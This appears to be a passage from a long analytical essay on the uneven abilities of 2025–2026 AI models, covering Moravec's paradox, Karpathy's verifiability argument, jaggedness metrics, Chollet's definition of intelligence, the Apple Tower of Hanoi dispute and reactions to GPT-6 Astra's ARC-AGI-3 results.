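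A harder prediction, given a 20% chance, was that a model would win the card game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. By August this hadn't happened. Agents in a harness built for the game had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Planned Obsolescence cautions that tasks that are easy to specify are convenient to forecast and tend to be easier for AI, so the early successes may exaggerate the overall pace of progress.

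### Easy tasks that models still failed

| Task | Latest result | Date | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading analogue clocks | about 50%, GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 89.1% |
| Making only legal moves in chess | leading models still make illegal ones | July 2026 | competent players rarely make one |
| Starting an unfamiliar Pokémon game | part of the first mission in nearly nine hours, Claude Fable 5 | about August 2026 | 40 to 60 minutes |
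| Organising a child's birthday party | no documented case from start to finish | August 2026 | ordinary parents do it |
| Automating routine office work (AutomationBench) | 41.4%, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no score available |

The birthday party was another of the January forecasts, also at 80%. The agent would have to find a date, invite about 20 guests, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. Planned Obsolescence calls the outcome unclear, because models seem able to do every part, and someone may have had an agent plan a whole party without publishing the result. Setting up the agent may be more trouble than planning the party. A wedding with 100 guests was clearly still out of reach.

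AutomationBench may not belong on a list of easy tasks, since nobody has published how well people do on it. But scores on it are rising fast. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 5, from July, scores 26.9%, and Astra, from September, scores 41.4%.

The clock result is the oldest in the table and the most likely to be out of date, because models that can run Python could measure the angles of the hands. ClockBench is small, so testing the newest models on it would take little time or money.

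## Moravec's paradox and uneven abilities

For the AI models of early 2026, reading a clock was harder than winning a mathematics olympiad medal, which is the reverse of what almost everyone finds. AI researchers noticed such reversals long before language models existed. In his 1988 book Mind Children, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Researchers now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

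### Old skills and recent ones

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has greatly refined these skills. People use them without conscious effort, which hides how complicated they are. He estimated that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old, which has left evolution little time to improve it. People therefore do it slowly and badly, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them. On this view, long division feels harder than recognising a face because the brain is poorly equipped for division, although recognising the face takes far more computation.

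*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the assumption that tasks easy for people will be easy for machines among the fallacies that have misled the field. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng offered the rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Most people can see in about a second that a dog in a picture has five legs, but the leading models of 2025 nearly always miscounted the legs.

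Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends the paradox but doesn't think a skill's age fully explains it. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He thinks a skill must also have strongly affected an animal's chances of surviving and having offspring. He also argues that genes can't contain the skill of seeing, because by his estimates the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. So evolution must have produced a brain that learns to see from little experience. If that is right, a machine that learns less efficiently could catch up by training on far more data.

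### Screens, caves and customers

The paradox explains part of the models' trouble with game screens. A person's brain groups the dots on a Game Boy screen into a character, a floor and a tree before any conscious thought. Nobody can write down complete rules for this, so a model has to learn it from pictures, without the head start that evolution gives a child. But a player also has to know conventions that are too recent for evolution to matter. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, identified the Pokémon Center's blue roof correctly but mistook the building for a shop.

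Navigation fits Moravec's paradox better. Animals have had to find their way back to food and shelter for as long as they have been able to move, and most people keep a rough sense of where they entered a building without trying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon. Planning a long route on a map, which people find tiring, was easier for machines. Ordinary software does it almost instantly, and Gemini's pathfinder found routes of up to 50 moves once it had an accurate map. The fit is still imperfect, because the game shows the cave from above as a grid of squares, unlike the places where a sense of direction evolved.

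Sensing a bad deal is probably an old skill too, because people exchanged food and favours long before they had money. Most people would be suspicious of board minutes that made everything in the shop free, even before they could explain why. The agents in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom discussed the forged minutes and accepted them.

The rest of shop-keeping is recent. People have kept accounts for only a few thousand years, so by Moravec's argument the work should be easy for a machine. A conventional program handled it well, beating four of the five language models that managed 20 simulated vending machines. But Claudius, the office shopkeeper, did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack. Erdil expected AI to take over parts of senior management fairly early, because managing large organisations is so new that people are bad at it, though he warned that training data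 would be scarce.

Moravec's paradox doesn't fully fit language models, partly because they work differently from the programs Moravec had in mind. Those programs followed explicit rules, so they could get arithmetic and logic right without having to learn them. A language model learns even arithmetic from examples, so it lacks some of the strengths that made the paradox striking in 1988.

### Was the paradox ever tested?

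The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four cells in this table.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
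|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices |

Suppose 100 tasks are divided evenly among four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, hard only for people, and hard only for AI. You then can't predict whether a task is hard for AI from whether it is hard for people. But the first two groups tend to drop out of the discussion. Measuring brightness is easy for both, so a program that does it draws little attention, and predicting hit songs is hard for both, so few serious researchers work on it. Among the remaining tasks, such as web search and soccer, every task that is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse.

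Many of the tests that models failed share a bias toward tasks that people can do. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) describes a listening test that deliberately uses tasks that are trivial for people and hard for machines. Chollet's team similarly kept only puzzles that people had solved. A model that fails such a test has a real weakness, but its failure doesn't show that tasks people find easy are generally hard for AI.

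*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how hard the same puzzles were for people, GPT, Claude and Gemini, using five families of puzzles that included mazes, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. The models' results correlated with one another about as strongly, at 0.60 to 0.72. This contradicts the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but not Moravec's own version, because he compared different kinds of skill and these correlations compare puzzles of the same kind.

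Narayanan also points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects in about 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind this improvement in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but weren't yet running them on graphics chips. Narayanan warns that a similar breakthrough in robotics could surprise anyone who relies on the paradox. A defender of the paradox could answer that recognising objects is only one part of vision, since models were still miscounting animals' legs in 2025.

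Readers of AI as Normal Technology offered other defences of the paradox. One wrote that it was never meant to cover every task, only to express the irony that chess is trivial for computers and filling a dishwasher is hard. That may be what Moravec meant, but an irony can't be used to predict which task AI will master next. Another reader argued that the physical world contains more information, since a chess position fits into 32 bytes, while even exabytes (billions of gigabytes) would not be enough to describe a flower fully. This is a good explanation of why robotics is difficult, but it can't explain why models failed at ARC-AGI-3, where a whole screen of 4,096 cells in 16 colours takes up only 2,048 bytes.

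Narayanan's last objection is to the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, could plan how to stack blocks but failed outside such closed worlds, because reasoning about real situations requires common sense. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the skills that evolved earlier. He suggests that AI reasons well in chess and less well in law because a program can immediately check millions of chess games but not millions of legal arguments.

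### What models can practise

Many AI researchers attribute the unevenness to how companies train models. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) argues that models improve fastest at tasks that they can practise and that a program can check.

Language models are first trained on text. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Companies then train the models further with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, for example, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. For code, the program runs tests on what the model wrote.

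Karpathy says this kind of practice requires that a model can start again and make many attempts efficiently, and that an automatic process can score each attempt. Where all three conditions hold, he expects models to improve rapidly and perhaps overtake the best experts. Elsewhere, progress depends on imitating examples or on skills that may carry over from other tasks.

This explains the office shop better than evolution does. A real shop runs in real time, nobody can rewind it, and the loss from a bad discount may not show up in the accounts until later. A simulated shop avoids all three problems, and the best average balance on one, Vending-Bench 2, nearly tripled in ten months. But nobody has shown that companies trained their models on simulations like it.

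Karpathy has since extended the idea. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach recounts Karpathy's complaint that models which excel at code and mathematics can still tell a user to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to come too. According to notes by the blogger dsebastien, Karpathy now describes capability as the product of four factors: how easily a program can check the task, how much attention companies give it in training, how well the data cover it, and its economic value. A low value for any one factor is therefore enough to make a model weak at the task.

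Chess shows that models can do badly at a task even when their answers are easy to check. A program can easily tell whether a move is legal, and there are huge numbers of recorded games, but leading models were still making illegal moves in July 2026. Perhaps companies give chess little attention. In support of this, cussid-huaz's *Jagged Intelligence* relays an anecdote from Karpathy that GPT-4 played much better chess than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. But companies rarely disclose what they train on, and if we infer low attention from poor performance, the formula can explain any result.

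### A scored game with no walkthrough

The evolutionary and training explanations lead to different predictions about a new game that has a clear score but little text about it. If the training explanation is right, a model should do badly at first because it has read little about the game. It should then improve rapidly once its developer lets it practise on similar games, provided the game restarts quickly and keeps its own score. If the evolutionary explanation is right, progress should be slow, because exploring unfamiliar surroundings is an evolutionarily old skill and people's advantage at it shouldn't disappear within months.

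The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in six months with a simple harness, which fits the training account better than the paradox. ARC Prize says the games isolate abstract reasoning. If so, they don't test an ancient skill, and the rise may not count against the paradox. But the paradox then doesn't explain why the models did so badly in March, because Moravec expected machines to be good at abstract reasoning. The training account has a gap too, because no company has confirmed that it trained on similar games.

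Claude Fable 5's two Pokémon runs also support the training explanation over the evolutionary one. The model got about three times as far in FireRed as in a fan-made game with almost the same graphics and controls, a difference the evolutionary account does not explain. This evidence is less clear, however, because the fan-made game had a harder opening.

Robots' difficulty with housework doesn't show which explanation is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Moravec would expect this, because using one's hands is an ancient skill. But housework is also hard to practise automatically, because a robot can't try again with a plate it has broken.

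Researchers could compare the evolutionary and training-data explanations more systematically. Erdil suggests that people differ little at skills that evolution has refined, so AI should learn a task early if excellent performers are far better than average ones. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses this variation to represent the evolutionary explanation and treats the amount of training data as a separate factor. The measure has an obvious weakness, because people can also differ little at skills that did not evolve, such as reading a clock, which nearly all adults learned as children.

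Both explanations may be right, since evolution can explain why a child needs so little practice to see and move well, and training can explain which tasks models learn first.

### Putting numbers on a jagged profile

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) adds that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. The experiment measured people working with AI, so some of the bad results may have come from consultants trusting the AI's wrong answers.

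In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored models on ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's results on many tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
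| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored four points for visual processing, two for interpreting pictures and videos and two for generating them. It scored none for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape, or for scanning a complicated picture, such as a maze. It also scored zero on a small test, similar to ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone.

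Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which a tester might check by asking for an address from earlier in the day or the ending of yesterday's draft of a novel. Hendrycks and colleagues call using a long context window in place of such memory a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides the weakness and fails when a task needs days or weeks of history. The Pokémon runs partly support this, since Opus 4.5's notes helped it in the Safari Zone but misled it in the Cinnabar Mansion.

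Critics mostly object to how the ten scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an ordinary average lets great strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would solve that problem, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

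People grade many of the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for leaving unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A score of 100 points requires mastery of everything on the list, so it is above the level of an ordinary graduate.

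In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different measure and illustrate it with two Gemini models. They calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task, limit extreme values to 3 in either direction, and use the spread of the results as a "jaggedness index". An index of zero means the model is the same distance above or below the human average on every task.

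Their example has only two tasks: a mathematics exam and the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above average | 1.02 below average | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above average | 0.47 above average | 0.91 |

The newer model looks much smoother, but partly because it had little room to improve in mathematics. It scored 14.25 out of 15, and a perfect score would be only 2.50 standard deviations above average. Morris and colleagues also compare the models with experts in mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles. Using ordinary people for both would probably make the models' profiles look more jagged. They present the figures only as an illustration and say that nobody has yet measured jaggedness properly.

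In August 2026, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* gave a broader set of estimates, rating several systems on eight abilities. Two Gemini 3 models rated highest overall. The systems were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, instrumental reasoning (working out how to reach a goal) and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight).

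Infants learn object permanence very early, so Moravec would have expected it to rank low. The high rank of social understanding is harder for him to explain, because judging other people is also an old skill. The training account can explain it, since novels, letters and online discussions are full of people interpreting one another's motives. The abilities also ranked in much the same order in all the systems, so the unevenness probably doesn't come from one company's choices.

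## Whether the failures show a lack of general ability

In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the newsletter writer Alberto asked how a model that worked on unsolved mathematical problems could do so badly at games that people beat fairly easily. One possible answer is that its training had prepared it very well for mathematics but it had little general intelligence. Whether that is right depends partly on what intelligence is.

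### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. Skill at chess doesn't show the same general ability to learn in a machine, because its makers can produce the skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice.

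Chollet's extreme example is a program with a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a huge number of game situations. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would be useless at the next game until someone filled in another table. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the team game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

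The full definition uses the mathematics of information. In a much simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task earns

generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. If a top Dota player has practised for 10,000 hours, OpenAI Five had about 39,000 times as much experience, so it earns far less for the same skill. The person's knowledge from the rest of life also belongs in the denominator, which narrows the gap.

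Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate this ratio for a current language model, because the companies don't disclose how much relevant practice their models had. The ARC tests are meant to avoid this problem by using tasks that are new to everyone.

On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree, and human intelligence has a limited range too. Chollet points out that people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest. So failures at easy tasks could show that a model has less general intelligence than a person, but not that it has none.

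### The argument

Applied to the failures of 2025 and early 2026, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system is generally intelligent to the extent that it learns unfamiliar tasks efficiently, given its prior knowledge and experience.
2. The medals followed vast preparation, so they are weak evidence of efficient learning.
3. The games and puzzles that defeated the models were unfamiliar, and people find them easy.
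4. The models had a fair chance at them, including the information and memory they needed.
5. So the models had much less general intelligence than ordinary people.

Some critics also predict that more training of the same kind won't close the gap. Chollet (2025) claimed in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, "has plateaued on true generalization".

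Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks work well on cases close to their training data and become unreliable further away. This would explain why the same model can win a mathematics medal and get lost in a Pokémon cave. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbolic models of the world, and recalls in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he has campaigned for this for nearly a decade.

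The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares models with new employees. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but improves by learning from mistakes and picking up the employer's preferences. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) calls models' lack of such continual learning a huge bottleneck. Claude Opus 4 could rewrite the automatic transcripts of Patel's interviews but couldn't learn his preferences over time, so he still hired a person for the job.

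In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, this practice is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't imminent. But practice in Excel could pay for itself within a year, even if models learned to teach themselves the year after.

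### Is learning efficiency the right measure?

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. OpenAI's charter defines AGI without mentioning learning, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. By that definition, it doesn't matter how a system got its skills, and the office shop's losses count for more than a low score on coloured grids because shop-keeping is paid work.

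The claim that medals reflect preparation can also be challenged, because contest problems are new each year and models have since gone beyond contests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on a recent bound of 240. That result can't have been in the model's training data. But models get enormous amounts of practice in mathematics, so even an original proof is weak evidence about how quickly a model would learn a skill nobody had prepared it for.

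The tasks were also more familiar to the models, or harder for people, than the argument requires. Models had memorized much of Pokémon's plot, and ARC-AGI-3's human testers often failed.

### Did the models have a fair chance?

A good chess player who couldn't see the board, or who forgot every plan after each move, would lose many games, but those losses wouldn't show that the player couldn't reason. OpenAI made a similar argument in July, when it found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled once the harness stopped discarding the model's earlier work. OpenAI also mentions an earlier case where a harness that dropped the model's reasoning caused a low score on a public test. Other published failures may have the same cause.

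Improvement with a better harness doesn't prove that the model's reasoning was sound all along. With its memory restored, Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the human testers. A harness can also supply much more than memory. Chollet argued in 2019 that when an engineer solves a problem and writes the solution into a program, the intelligence is the engineer's, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

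This objection applies to some harnesses much more than others. Joel Zhang's harness for Gemini included a helper whose instructions explained Pokémon's boulder puzzles, so Zhang supplied part of the insight. OpenAI's two settings contained no information about any game. A practical test is whether the same harness also helps with a game its designer has never seen.

Astra can now supply some of this insight. ARC Prize ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, then modelled the moving guards. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results with people's, because its human testers had neither a programming tool nor a notepad.

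### Later models and lasting skills

The prediction that more training won't help has fared worst. Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games even in the Standard harness, which supplied no advice about them. OpenAI also points to a recording by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which Sol wins a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training cutoff. However, the game is a sequel, and Sol's training data probably included a lot about the original. One recorded win also doesn't show how often Sol loses.

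High scores on new games might still come from practice on similar ones. Also, Chollet's prediction was about pretraining, so it could be correct if the improvement came from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

Patel's objection still holds despite the high scores, because even if a model masters a game in one session, the next copy has to start again once that session and its notes are gone. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

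By September 2026 OpenAI offered something more limited in Codex, its programming tool, where Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. This preserves what the model learned, but the model itself doesn't change. It still depends on its notes, whereas an employee who has learned a manager's preferences usually doesn't need to look them up.

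The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that, in his experience, once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. Other people can then copy the setup, whereas every new employee has to learn the job. This makes the weakness Patel describes matter less, at least for tasks that don't change, but a person still has to work out the setup first.

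### A dispute about the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tried to measure the limits of reasoning with four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

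Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with versions that answer directly. They ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per run. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to reason less, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

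*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the token limit. The comment also suggests that models can to some extent detect such limits. If so, a model may stop early when the full solution would not fit, which would explain why the reasoning got shorter.

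Some of the puzzles were also impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of clients and bodyguards cross in a small boat, and no client may be with another's bodyguard unless their own is there too. The Apple team used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. No more than five pairs can cross in that boat, so failing to solve a larger version was not an error. The comment's human co-author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but anyone can check whether a puzzle has a solution.

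These objections don't apply to every puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, and in a third puzzle, Checker Jumping, the solutions stay short. Swapping 20 red checkers with 20 blue ones takes 440 moves, which would easily fit within the limit. However, finding the solution could take many more tokens than writing it down.

A later experiment suggests another cause, which is that small errors add up over many moves. If a disk move is about as error-prone as an addition in Sinha and colleagues' test of running totals, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have a 79% chance of solving a seven-disk puzzle without a mistake, 15% for ten disks and 2% for 11. GPT-5 would have a chance of about 81% for 11 disks. So accuracy can collapse as a puzzle grows even if the model understands it just as well. This would also explain why giving the model the algorithm didn't help, because a model that makes copying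 errors will make them with or without it.

The comment recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a program, to separate understanding from execution. Astra's maze programs show that a 2026 model can express a solution this way. Apple's result still matters for anyone who needs a model to carry out thousands of steps by itself, but it is poor evidence about general intelligence in Chollet's sense. The Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a well-known solution, so it tests careful execution more than the ability to learn something new.

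### Who changed their mind in 2026

Before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In February he expected models to master the test in about a year, or sooner if companies targeted it directly. After Astra's result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

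His organisation had made a similar adjustment before. When o3 did well on the first ARC puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called for everyone to update their intuitions about AI. But ARC Prize didn't declare success after the high scores in either 2024 or 2026. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

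OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at Astra's launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that people will look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the moment AGI was created. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. The research firm Forrester did make the claim, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It says Astra meets a definition it had published 13 months earlier, and complains that the industry keeps extending the definition of AGI. Forrester and ARC Prize don't necessarily disagree about what Astra can do, because ARC Prize's standard for AGI, learning any skill as efficiently as a person, is much higher.

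Marcus took Astra as support for his existing position. The compact notes Astra wrote about each game looked to him like the symbolic world models he had been recommending, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see them in an OpenAI product. He called the model impressive and his own verdict very tentative. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability is, and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

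Early results on broader tests partly supported his caution. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers knowledge, programming and reading, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, according to OpenAI's launch table. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. But Pixel Magazine reports that Astra came clearly first on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests.

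If ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability, such a large improvement should have helped with other tasks too. The index stayed flat, which could mean that Astra mainly got better at games of this kind. But the index measures knowledge and practised skills, which Chollet considers poor evidence of intelligence, so he could expect it to miss a real improvement in learning.

Marcus has also committed to a more specific test, a bet about ten tasks for AI that he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no system that had succeeded at any of them.
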